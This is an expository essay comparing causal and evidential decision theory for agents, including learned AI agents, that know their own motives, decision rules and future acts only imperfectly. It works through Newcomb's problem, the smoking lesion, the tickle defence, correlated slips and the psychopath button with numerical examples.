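# Causal and Evidential Decision Theory for Learned Agents with Imperfect Self-Knowledge

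## Causal and evidential decision theory, and what each assumes an agent knows about itself

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In two of its main theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent has credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1, and utilities, which are numbers for how much it wants each outcome. It picks the act with the highest weighted average utility. The theories differ in how they set the weights. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes CDT as evaluating what an agent can expect to bring about by acting, and EDT as evaluating what evidence the act gives it.

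Philosophers mostly discuss both theories for an ideal agent that knows its own mind. People fall short of that ideal, and so may a learned agent, meaning a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than from a rule a programmer wrote. How much the two theories disagree depends a good deal on what the agent knows about its motives, its upcoming choice and its reasoning.

### The two formulas

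Let A be an act, S a state of the world, and u(S, A) the utility of doing A when S holds. The sums run over all states.

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) u(S, A)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(S) u(S, A)

P(S | A) is the probability of the state given the act, defined as P(S & A) / P(A). V measures how good the news would be if the agent learned it would do A. U uses the same state probabilities for every act.

The states in the second formula must not depend on what the agent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat "pass" and "fail" as fixed when they depend on whether he studies. David Lewis avoided this mistake by making each state a full statement of how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. Suppose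 the student gives probability 0.3 to "I pass either way", 0.5 to "I pass only if I study" and 0.2 to "I fail either way", and that passing adds 10 to his utility and studying subtracts 1. Then U is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 for studying and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for not studying. If his decision is no evidence about which of the three statements is true, P(S | A) equals P(S), so V equals U and the two theories agree.

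### Newcomb's problem

Causal and evidential decision theory can recommend different acts when an act correlates with a state that it does not cause. Such a decision is called a Newcomb-like problem, after a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's puzzle, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

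| | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Say the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that utility is just money. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, does the sums for EDT:

V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

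For CDT, write p for the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, so the same p appears in both lines:

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 for every value of p. An evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes two.

The CDT formula also requires states that do not depend on what the agent does. "The prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" are not states in Lewis's sense, because the agent's choice affects whether the prediction is right. Putting 0.9 and 0.1 into the formula as their probabilities would therefore misuse it, and one-boxing would come out ahead, 900,000 to 101,000, exactly as under EDT.

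The conflict arises even when the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) shows that if the predictor's accuracy is R, an evidential agent takes one box whenever R × 1,000,000 is greater than 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005.

Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the game rewards irrationality. Some add that an agent who expects to play the game should become disposed to take one box, because the predictor would detect that disposition, even though taking both is still the rational act once the contents are fixed. These theorists treat how to act and what kind of agent to be as separate questions.

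### The smoking lesion and screening off

In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion makes people inclined to smoke and gives them cancer. Smoking is pleasant and, in the usual version, harmless, but smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers because they are more likely to have the lesion. Should an agent who enjoys smoking, and doesn't know whether it has the lesion, smoke?

The causal structure has three nodes:

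smoking ← lesion → cancer

Suppose half the population has the lesion. Of those with it, 90% smoke, and of those without it, 10% do. Whether or not they smoke, 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it get cancer. The cancer rate is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% among smokers and 17% among non-smokers. An agent that applies EDT knowing only these rates will treat smoking as strong evidence that it will get cancer, and will abstain if cancer is bad enough. But if the agent knows it has the lesion, its chance of cancer is 80% whether or not it smokes, so smoking gives it no further evidence about cancer.

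A fact C screens off an act A from a state E when P(E | C & A) = P(E | C), so once the agent knows C, learning A does not change the probability of E. In the diagram, the only path from smoking to cancer runs through the lesion, so knowing whether the agent has the lesion blocks that path and screens off smoking from cancer.

CDT reaches the same conclusion without that knowledge. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) describes the difference between the two theories as one between conditioning and intervening. Conditioning on smoking means considering the people who in fact smoke, including what their smoking reveals about its causes. Intervening means removing whatever normally determines smoking and setting it directly, which leaves the lesion unchanged. Under intervention, the chance of cancer is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45% whether or not the agent smokes,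 so the causal agent smokes for the pleasure.

Screening off can happen in Newcomb's problem too. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a philosophy graduate student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. The oracle had asked her only whether she was a philosophy graduate student, and she knew that nearly all such students take both boxes. She could therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box was empty, and even an evidential agent who knows that takes both boxes to get the extra $1,000. So the 90% in the EDT sum has to be the agent's own probability that the forecast is right, given each act and everything else the agent knows, including what it knows about itself. The predictor's record with other people isn't enough to determine that probability.

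### The twin prisoner's dilemma, and a third theory

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the twin version, each player knows that the other is a psychological copy of itself. An evidential agent cooperates, because its cooperating is strong evidence that the twin cooperates too. A causal agent defects, because its choice has no effect on the twin's, so two causal twins end up worse off than if both had cooperated.

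Under functional decision theory (FDT), described in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that has the best consequences, counting the effects everywhere someone runs or predicts that procedure. The agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. It smokes in the smoking lesion problem, because the lesion neither runs nor predicts the procedure.

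### Five things an ideal agent knows

The formulas take P and u as given. The ideal agent they assume knows its beliefs and desires, its decision rule, and its act credences (the probability it gives to each act while deliberating). It also knows that it will carry out what it chooses, and it knows everything that follows from what it knows. Real agents may lack any of these kinds of knowledge, and the theories do not rely on them equally.

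Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, argue that agents are imperfectly reliable at identifying their own credences, utilities and available acts. Such an agent can still maximise expected utility, because the formulas require it to have credences but don't require it to be certain what they are. It can still do badly, however. In one of their cases, Jane has credence 1/2 that it will rain, but is only 50% sure that this is her credence. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain is something other than 1/2 and loses her $1 if it is 1/2. She values the bet at 50 cents and takes it, but because her credence is in fact 1/2, she was bound to lose. Both CDT and EDT face this problem, and EDT faces another in Newcomb-like cases. An agent that knows its own motives may find that they screen off its act from the state the act is correlated with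 (the tickle defence), but an agent that doesn't know them may not. EDT therefore depends more heavily than CDT on the assumption that an agent knows its own motives, since CDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem is the same whatever the agent knows about them.

Knowing its motives is less useful to an agent that doesn't know its decision rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this point to Paul Horwich, who raised it against the tickle defence. Someone may know what she believes and wants but doubt that she chooses by maximising expected utility, and then her choice can still be evidence about the prediction. EDT again depends on the agent knowing its own rule, while CDT hardly does. FDT depends on this most, since an agent can't count the places where its procedure runs without some idea of what the procedure is.

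Act credences enter EDT through the definition of P(S | A), which has P(A) in the denominator. An act the agent is certain it won't perform gives a division by zero. EDT therefore needs act credences to be above zero, but as long as the conditional probabilities stay fixed it doesn't matter how far above. CDT is nearly the reverse. P(A) appears nowhere in its formula, and a causal agent need not assign one. But if the agent does have act credences, they have to cohere with its P(S). In Newcomb's problem, an agent that gives probability q to taking one box should give the million a probability of 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q). That does no harm there, because both boxes win by 1,000 at any q. In other games the size of the credence settles the choice. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, discusses one that Ellery Eells and William Harper devised, in which a very accurate predictor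 has forecast only whether the agent will choose act C:

| | Forecast: C | Forecast: not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

U is highest for B when the agent's probability that the forecast was C is below 1/3, for C when that probability is between 1/3 and 1/2, and for A when it is above 1/2. With a predictor this accurate, the probability is close to the agent's credence that it will choose C. Eells and Harper think B is correct whatever the probability, because only B is ratifiable, meaning that it is still best if we suppose the agent has settled on it. Armendt disagrees and says the agent should choose whichever option has the highest U given its present credences.

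Some philosophers doubt that a deliberating agent can have credences about its own acts at all. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction (*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*). Artificial agents, however, can literally have such credences. Isaacs and Levinstein note that a reinforcement learner, a program trained to maximise reward, may explicitly represent its probability of taking a given action in a given state. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) also includes such credences in its account of agents that act repeatedly. The agent's model of its environment contains beliefs about its own future actions, so the agent also models itself.

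Another assumption is that the agent will do what it chooses. Both theories rank only acts that the agent can adopt at will, but EDT needs something further, as Armendt shows with Bas van Fraassen's variant of the twin dilemma. Each prisoner thinks that he might slip, choosing to cooperate and then defecting, or the reverse, and that his slips correlate with his twin's. Suppose he knows his beliefs, desires and deliberation perfectly, so that his choice gives him no further evidence about the twin. His act still does, because it also reflects whether he slipped, and no amount of knowledge about his motives will remove that evidence. EDT therefore favours cooperation again, while CDT still favours defection.

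Eells and Elliott Sober answered that an agent who expects such lopsided slips does not face a problem fit for rational choice. Armendt's reply seems right whichever theory one favors. Slips can be lopsided without making any act inevitable, and an agent can use advice as long as deliberation makes some difference to what it does. Huttegger takes a more conciliatory position but reaches a compatible conclusion, that the two theories conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

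The last assumption is built into probability theory. A coherent agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so it is certain of everything that follows from what it is certain of. If it also knew its own program and inputs exactly, it would know its choice before making it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls the ideal causal agent impractical because CDT assumes total knowledge of the world. Real agents have limited computation, so they have logical uncertainty, meaning they are unsure what follows from things they already know. EDT and CDT depend equally on the assumption, since both use P. The assumption is awkward for FDT because the agent has to ask what would happen if its procedure returned an output that logic rules out.

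### Four ways to be wrong about oneself

An agent's self-model is the set of probabilities it assigns to its own motives, dispositions and future acts. Sjölander's notation helps distinguish the self-model from the facts about the agent. He gives each agent a variable M for its subjective model of the world and defines both theories in terms of M, so two agents with different models can follow the same theory and act differently. The part of M that describes the agent itself can be wrong in at least four ways, which can be compared using an agent that in fact takes one box in 70% of Newcomb problems.

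An agent may have no idea whether its rate is 5% or 95%, and spread its probability accordingly. This uncertainty leaves correlations in place, so an agent that knows nothing about its lesion faces the full gap between 73% and 17%. An agent may even be unsure which agent it is. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem would have to simulate the participant's thoughts, and that if the simulation is conscious, a participant cannot tell whether it is the simulated one. Its choice might then cause the million to be in the box, so on his analysis CDT also favours taking one box.

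Noise is random error around the truth. An agent's readings of its own rate might be 60%, then 78%, then 71%, with an average that is about right. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358, so some noise is unavoidable. A noisy sign of the lesion weakens the link between smoking and cancer but doesn't remove it.

If the agent's readings are biased, they tend to err in the same direction. They cluster around 90%, and taking more of them doesn't remove the error. Under CDT, a modest bias can change which act the agent chooses. In the three-act game above, raising the probability of a forecast of C from 0.3 to 0.4 changes the best choice from B to C.

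An agent whose self-knowledge is noisy or biased can also be too confident in it, for example by treating a single reading of 90% as exact. An evidential agent that wrongly believes it has seen all its motives will conclude that they screen off its act from the prediction, and take both boxes. If the predictor relied on something the agent can't see, the act and the prediction are still correlated, and the agent has chosen badly by the standard of its own theory. Causal agents are no less vulnerable to overconfidence about what they can do. Isaacs and Levinstein describe John, who bends to pick up $100 from the pavement. His back gives out, he doesn't get the money, and he spends three days in hospital in traction.

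## How knowing one's own motives can remove the disagreement

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is bad news only because the agent doesn't know whether it has the lesion. Some defenders of EDT have argued that a rational agent always knows enough about itself to remove this kind of bad news, so EDT and CDT lead to the same choice. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence.

The tickle defense is named after an imaginary signal. Huttegger describes an agent in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in the left little finger if the million is in the opaque box, and feels nothing if the box is empty. An agent who knows about this signal knows what the box contains before choosing, so choosing gives it no further evidence about the contents. An evidential agent with this knowledge therefore takes both boxes, whether or not it feels the tickle.

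Real decisions rarely come with a signal like that. In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires always serves as a substitute. A proposition that fully describes those beliefs and desires is now called a metatickle.

### Eells's argument

Let A be the act, S the state correlated with it, C their common cause, and T the metatickle. In the smoking case, C is the lesion. In Newcomb's problem, C is whatever feature of the agent's mind the predictor relied on, since something about the agent must make its choices predictable.

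Eells's central assumption is that the common cause, C, leads a rational person to an act by giving him beliefs and desires that make the act come out best when he weighs his options. Huttegger quotes this assumption from Eells's 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. The lesion makes cigarettes attractive, and the person then decides to smoke, rather than the lesion directly moving his hand towards the cigarette. Eells also assumes that the agent believes this account of how the common cause works.

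*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* puts the argument in terms of probabilities. With the intermediate steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. The common cause affects the act only through beliefs and desires. Given T, the act is therefore equally probable with or without the cause: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
2. If C makes no difference to the probability of A, then A makes no difference to the probability of C. By Bayes's theorem, P(C | A & T) = P(C | T) × P(A | C & T) / P(A | T). The last two terms are equal, so P(C | A & T) = P(C | T).
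3. The act was evidence about the state only because C influences both. Since the act is no longer evidence about C, it is no longer evidence about the state: P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).
4. The agent knows T, so T is already part of what its probabilities take into account. That makes P(S | A) equal to P(S), and the formulas for V and U give the same number.

Suppose the predictor in a Newcomb problem is right 90% of the time, and an agent recognises in itself the motives of a typical one-boxer. It therefore assigns a probability of 0.9 to the million being in the opaque box, whatever it chooses. Then V is 900,000 for taking one box and 901,000 for taking both. If the agent instead recognises the motives of a typical two-boxer, V is 100,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. EDT recommends taking both boxes in either case.

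The tickle defence therefore gives up one-boxing, which many people consider the main attraction of EDT. Huttegger says evidentialists can either defend one-boxing or try to fit causal concerns into their theory. Eells tried the second, and his argument will appeal only to people who already think CDT's answers are right. His evidential agent also earns no more than a causal one. If it takes both boxes and the predictor is good, it will usually find the opaque box empty.

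Armendt lists three conditions that the defence needs. The agent's choices must depend only on its beliefs, desires and rational deliberation, and it must know that they do. It must be sufficiently aware of those beliefs and desires and of how it deliberates. If it sometimes fails to do what it chose, the failures must not be skewed in a way that correlates with the state. Armendt doubts that rationality requires any of this. Critics of the defence have attacked each condition, but the awareness condition is the easiest to quantify.

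### How accurate does self-knowledge have to be?

Eells assumes that the agent knows T for certain. The following example uses invented numbers to show what happens when the agent's knowledge of its motives is good but imperfect.

Half the population carries a gene that causes an illness with a utility of −100. The gene also makes people more likely to want to smoke. 90% of carriers have this desire, compared with 10% of non-carriers. Of the people with the desire, 90% smoke, compared with 10% of those without it. The gene affects smoking only through the desire, and smoking has no effect on the illness. For simplicity, smoking has a utility of 10 whether or not a person has the desire.

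An agent with no self-knowledge calculates that a carrier smokes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a non-carrier with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Because half the population carries the gene, those are also the probabilities of having the gene given smoking and given abstaining. The gene is therefore more probable by 0.64 given smoking than given abstaining. An evidential agent treats that difference as a loss of 64, which far outweighs the pleasure of smoking, so it abstains.

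Now let the agent examine itself and conclude that it has the desire. Call this conclusion its self-report, and let r be the probability that such a report is correct. Smoking then supports the report and abstaining counts against it:

P(desire | report, smokes) = 0.9r / (0.9r + 0.1(1 − r))

P(desire | report, abstains) = 0.1r / (0.1r + 0.9(1 − r))

In either case, the probability of the gene is 0.1 + 0.8 × P(desire). Subtracting one from the other gives the gap, meaning the amount by which smoking raises the probability of the gene:

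gap = 64r(1 − r) / (9 + 64r(1 − r))

| Accuracy of self-report | Chance of gene if agent smokes | Chance of gene if agent abstains | Gap | V(smoke) | V(abstain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.820 | 0.180 | 0.640 | −72.0 | −18.0 |
| 90% | 0.890 | 0.500 | 0.390 | −79.0 | −50.0 |
| 95% | 0.895 | 0.643 | 0.252 | −79.5 | −64.3 |
| 99% | 0.899 | 0.833 | 0.066 | −79.9 | −83.3 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0 | −80.0 | −90.0 |

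An evidential agent smokes when 100 times the gap is less than 10. This requires r(1 − r) to be less than 1/64, so r must be above about 0.984. A causal agent smokes at every value of r, because it uses the same probability for the gene whether it is evaluating smoking or not smoking, so the expected utility of smoking is always 10 higher.

A self-report that is 90% accurate does little to remove the disagreement, because the agent's behaviour is also a 90% accurate sign of its desire. If the agent reports the desire and then abstains, the two pieces of evidence conflict and cancel out, and the agent is back to 50% on whether it has the desire and 50% on whether it has the gene. Abstaining is therefore still good news, because it suggests that the self-report was wrong. Only a self-report much more reliable than the act can stop the agent from reasoning this way.

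The 98.4% threshold is specific to this example, and it rises as the illness gets worse. If the illness were worth −1,000 and smoking were still worth 10, the agent's self-report would have to be about 99.86% accurate before EDT favoured smoking. If the illness were mild enough to be worth more than about −15.6, EDT would favour smoking even if the agent had no self-knowledge.

An agent can also pass the threshold by combining weaker evidence. Two self-reports that agree, each 90% accurate and with independent errors, raise the probability of the desire to 81/82, or about 98.8%, which is enough for an evidential agent to smoke. If the same bias produced both reports, the second would add nothing.

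The calculation uses the agent's own estimate of how accurate its self-reports are. An agent whose reports are 90% accurate, but who believes they are 99% accurate, will calculate a gap of 0.066 and smoke. With the correct figure, it would have calculated a gap of 0.39 and abstained. EDT and CDT then agree about what this agent should do given its beliefs, but only because it is overconfident. Researchers have to measure how accurate a trained system's self-reports are.

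The example also requires the 90% match between desire and act to hold for agents who reason as this one does. If everyone in a population followed EDT without self-knowledge, nobody would smoke, whatever they desired, and abstaining would no longer be evidence about anybody's genes. An agent who knew this would have no reason to expect good news from abstaining. The example therefore works best for an agent who isn't sure that its reasoning will control what it does, or isn't sure how many smokers reason the same way.

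### Agents who do not know their motives

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter criticised the defence in *Where the Tickle defence goes wrong* (1983); David Lewis had already raised, in 1981, what still seems to be the most important objection for agents with imperfect self-knowledge. Lewis granted that a fully rational agent never faces a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational. Someone who doesn't know why he wants to smoke still has to decide whether to smoke, and we can ask whether his method of deciding leads him to the right act.

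Eells himself saw some force in this. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel, 1986) quotes him as writing that "it is desirable for a decision theory to be applicable to less sophisticated agents". Eells suggested that this may have been part of why Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT in its modern form, revised the theory to require that choices be ratifiable.

One reply, which Huttegger gives, is that the comparison should use the best version of each theory. He follows James Joyce, a defender of CDT, in holding that a fully rational decision has to come from a maximally informed state of mind, and he treats deliberation as an idealised process that uses no resources. He acknowledges that this is a lot to ask of a real agent, but he wants to find out what the theories recommend at their best, not to design a theory for agents with limited abilities.

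That is a reasonable way to study the ideal, but it leaves Lewis's question unanswered, because an agent whose self-reports are 95% accurate can't act on the advice EDT would give it if those reports were perfect. In the smoking example, EDT's advice to this agent is to abstain, as the third row of the table shows.

An evidentialist could instead say that abstaining is the right choice for such an agent, since it learns something favourable about its genes by abstaining. This is consistent, but it abandons the tickle defence for the agents Lewis had in mind. It also favours a rule that leaves such agents worse off as a group. Suppose everyone in the example lacks self-knowledge and believes the stated correlations. If they all follow EDT, nobody smokes, half of them fall ill, and the average outcome is −50. If they all follow CDT, everyone smokes, the same half fall ill, and the average is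 −40. One-boxers can point out that they end up richer than two-boxers, but abstainers can't make a similar claim, because the illness depends on the gene and their decision rule has no effect on who carries it.

Armendt's objection about self-knowledge is narrower than Lewis's. He rejects the claim that an agent must have extensive self-knowledge to be rational. He doesn't deny that people can learn a great deal about their motives, and he thinks an agent that learns something by watching itself deliberate should use it. A causal agent can use whatever self-knowledge it has, but its choice in cases like the smoking example doesn't depend on having any.

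### Influences that bypass beliefs and desires

Even complete knowledge of T is not enough to remove the disagreement if the common cause can affect the act in some other way. For example, it might affect the agent's decision rule. Horwich's objection then applies, because an agent unsure of its own rule can still learn about the prediction from its choice.

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* quotes an answer from Eells's book. Eells assumed that the agent regards the common cause as too weak to change which act is correct given its beliefs and desires. The agent believes that other causes of its rationality, such as its training and genetic make-up, overwhelm any influence from the common cause.

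This is plausible for a gene that makes people like cigarettes. It is less plausible in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may have studied the training and make-up that gave the agent its decision rule. In that case, the common cause is also the cause of the agent's rationality. Eells's argument can still succeed, but only if the agent knows its decision rule as well as its beliefs and desires, and T includes them all.

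Armendt imagines an agent that believes that, in a random 1% of the problems it faces, space aliens influence its choice in ways that don't depend wholly on its beliefs and desires. The agent can't detect the influence before it chooses. In the other 99% of problems it is as rational as anyone could ask, but it doesn't know in any of them that its choice depends only on its beliefs and desires. Armendt thinks it would be absurd to say that decision theory provides no guidance for this agent.

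The aliens change what EDT recommends only if their interference is correlated with something the agent cares about. If they interfere at random, the agent's choice gives it no evidence about the million or the gene beyond what its motives already gave it. But if they tend to push people towards one box when the million is there, choosing one box is again evidence that the million is there, even for an agent that knows T.

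Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, makes these limits explicit in his version of the tickle defence. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), he assumes that the unwanted state produces the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires before the decision, and that the agent knows enough about them for the act to provide no further evidence of the state. He concludes that EDT and CDT agree when both conditions hold, and he thinks both do hold in realistic medical cases such as the smoking lesion.

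### Slips between choosing and acting

Eells's argument most directly concerns choices, while the formulas of EDT concern acts. An agent's act can differ from its choice. In van Fraassen's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example, each prisoner may slip and perform the act they did not choose, and the two prisoners' slips are correlated.

An agent with full self-knowledge has particular reason to worry about this. Suppose it knows its beliefs and desires, its decision rule and the outcome of its deliberation. Then it knows what it has chosen and could do otherwise only by slipping. When it asks what the other act would indicate about the world, it is therefore asking what a slip would indicate. So the more an agent knows about itself, the more EDT's verdict depends on what the agent believes about slips.

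Sobel gives van Fraassen's case some payoffs, which are prison terms with a minus sign:

| | Twin confesses | Twin stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −4 | 0 |
| Stay silent | −10 | −1 |

To see how the slips work, suppose a prisoner has chosen to confess and knows that his twin has too. He thinks that each of them has a 1% chance of slipping and staying silent, and that if he slips, there is a 90% chance that his twin slips as well. (These probabilities are invented.)

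If he stays silent, he has slipped, so his twin has probably slipped too:

V(silent) = 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−10) = −1.9

If the prisoner confesses, his twin has almost certainly confessed too, so V(confess) is about −4. EDT therefore ranks silence above confession, even though he knows his motives fully. If he changes his mind and chooses silence, EDT still ranks silence first, at about −1.0 against −3.6 for confessing. Under CDT, the chance that the twin slips and stays silent is 1% whatever the prisoner does. U is −3.96 for confessing and −9.91 for staying silent, so a causal prisoner confesses.

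Making slips rarer doesn't change this result. If each prisoner slipped only once in a million times, V(silent) would still be −1.9, because it depends on how often the twin slips when this prisoner slips. Silence keeps the higher value as long as the twin slips in more than roughly two-thirds of those cases.

Armendt identifies a condition, which he calls symmetric fallibility, that would rule out such cases. In each state of the world, the agent must be as likely to choose A but do the other act as to choose the other act but do A. The number of people in each state who do A by mistake then equals the number who choose A but fail to do it, so the people who do A face the same mix of states as the people who choose A. Under this condition, if choices give no evidence about the state, neither do acts. The condition fails in van Fraassen's case because, when the twin confesses, the agent is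 more likely to slip towards confessing than away from it.

Slips can also be harmless without balancing. In the smoking example, a tenth of the people with the desire don't smoke. These slips are independent of the gene, so the gap still falls to zero when the self-report is perfect. But suppose that among people with the desire, 92% of carriers smoke and 72% of non-carriers do. Since carriers make up 90% of this group, 90% of the group still smokes overall. For an agent who is certain that it has the desire, the probability of the gene is 0.92 if it smokes and 0.72 if it doesn't. An evidential agent counts this gap of 0.20 as a loss of 20 from smoking, which is more than smoking is worth, and knowing more about its desire can't reduce the gap.

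Eells and Sober thought that an agent who expects lopsided slips does not face a problem suited to decision theory. They also argued that EDT goes wrong only to the extent that a problem is unsuitable for rational choice. Armendt doubts that suitability comes in degrees of this kind, and points out that even if it did, EDT would still fail in problems that were suitable to a considerable degree.

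The prisoner's numbers support Armendt. His deliberation controls what he does 99% of the time, so it is well worth deliberating, and the asymmetry in his slips is less than one percentage point. EDT still ranks silence well above confession. It would do so even if he slipped only one time in a million, so the size of the failure isn't proportional to the asymmetry.

Sobel thinks van Fraassen's case of correlated slips is hard to make plausible. A stroke or a dose of a truth drug might stop a prisoner from acting on his decision, but it would be odd for this to happen to both prisoners at once. Whatever stops him also can't work by changing his mind, since he would then have made a new decision and wouldn't have slipped. Sobel adds that this doesn't matter to the theory, because the case only has to be possible. Correlated slips are much easier to imagine between two copies of one computer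 program, which could share a fault that turned the same decision into the same wrong output.

Ahmed accepts that similar agents in a prisoner's dilemma can be correlated in ways the tickle defence doesn't cover, including in how they reason and how they carry out their decisions. But he doesn't regard this as a problem for EDT, because he thinks cooperation is the right choice when the correlation is strong enough. So on his view, the original disagreement between the two theories remains in the cases where the agent's self-knowledge can't remove it.

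### When deliberation leads to different beliefs

Even if an agent meets all of Armendt's conditions, and by the end of its deliberation its act gives it no new evidence about the state, an evidential agent and a causal agent may still act differently. Sobel shows this with his Popcorn Problem.

A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, so he has decided to stay in his seat. He is also nearly sure that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too fast for anyone to notice, when and only when there is some left. Because he considers himself suggestible, he expects to change his mind and go only if the flashed word influences him. His going would therefore be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn.

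Sobel ranks the outcomes in words, from "very good" to "very bad". These numbers fit his ranking:

| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −5 | 0 |

Suppose the man's probability that there is popcorn is 0.02, but his probability that there is popcorn given that he goes is 0.98. On CDT, going is worth 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × (−10) = −9.6 and staying is worth −0.1, so he should stay. On EDT, going is worth 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−10) = 9.6 and staying is worth about 0, so he should go.

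If the man follows EDT and deliberates as Eells recommends, he sees that going looks better and becomes more confident that he will go. That makes him more confident that there is popcorn, which makes going look better still. By the end he is nearly certain that he will go and that there is popcorn, and the act gives no further evidence. The correlation has disappeared, as Eells predicted, and EDT still recommends going. Sobel thinks this is plainly wrong, because the man began nearly sure that there was no popcorn and has received no new information from outside.

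The two theories agree about what to do given any single set of final beliefs. For example, a causal agent who was convinced there was popcorn would go and get some. But the theories lead an agent who starts with the same beliefs to different final beliefs. This difference affects the choice in the popcorn case, because whether going is better than staying depends on whether there is popcorn. It can't affect the choice in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the agent believes about the million.

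Sobel's later paper, *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988), grants that ideal agents who attend to their metatickles plausibly never face certain Newcomb problems in which the two theories would have them act differently. But it argues that the theories would still have such agents act differently in some problems where neither act is better in every state, and hope for different things in some cases where someone else is choosing. For example, an onlooker who can't see a friend's motives may still regard the friend's one-boxing as good news.

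Eells denied that the Popcorn Problem is a counterexample. The version that uses a hidden signal does seem flawed. An evidential agent that knows its decision rule can see that it is about to go because of a calculation it would have made with or without the signal. Its going should then no longer be evidence that there is popcorn. The man in Sobel's story misses this because he believes that only the signal could change his mind, and an agent that understood its own reasoning wouldn't believe that.

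But Sobel notes that the same probabilities could arise because the manager is a very reliable predictor who stocks popcorn only when he expects someone to come for it. His prediction would likely match the man's final choice whatever led to it, so the choice would still be evidence about the popcorn even if the man knew why he was going. In this version the theories do disagree, though it is less obvious that staying is rational, since nearly everyone who goes to the counter finds popcorn there.

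## Predicting one's own choice while deliberating

An agent's act credences don't appear in the CDT formula, but they have to cohere with its P(S). With two acts, A and B:

P(S) = P(A) × P(S | A) + P(B) × P(S | B)

A causal agent's prediction of its own choice makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, but it can determine which act CDT favours when neither act is better in every state. Fusco (2023), who defends CDT against an objection from Adam Elga, calls this "decision dependence". CDT therefore depends on self-knowledge too, specifically the agent's knowledge of what it will do, whereas EDT's difficulty was with the agent's knowledge of why.

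### The psychopath button

Andy Egan published the best-known example in 2007, as an objection to CDT. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live among psychopaths than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. The following numbers fit the story:

| | Paul is not a psychopath | Paul is a psychopath |
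|---|---|---|
| Press | 10 | −100 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

If p is Paul's probability that he is a psychopath, U(press) = 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p, so pressing beats refraining when p is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. Paul has no special reason to think he is a psychopath and puts p at 0.01. Pressing is then worth 8.9, so he presses if he follows causal decision theory. If he follows evidential decision theory, he uses the probability that he is a psychopath given that he presses. If that probability is 0.9, V(press) is −89 and he refrains.

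Egan thinks pressing is irrational, and *Egan and Agents* reports that philosophers with no training in decision theory mostly agreed in informal polls. The case resembles the smoking lesion, but there the bad news is about a cancer that comes whether or not the agent smokes, while Paul's is about what pressing will cause. *Egan and Agents* therefore proposes that an agent should follow EDT unless it can tell beforehand that EDT will mislead it. In the smoking lesion the agent can tell, because abstaining is worse whether or not the lesion is there. Paul can't tell, because refraining is worse only if he is not a psychopath, and he can't be sure of that.

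Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that Egan's examples, including the button, don't refute CDT unless the familiar Newcomb problems already do.

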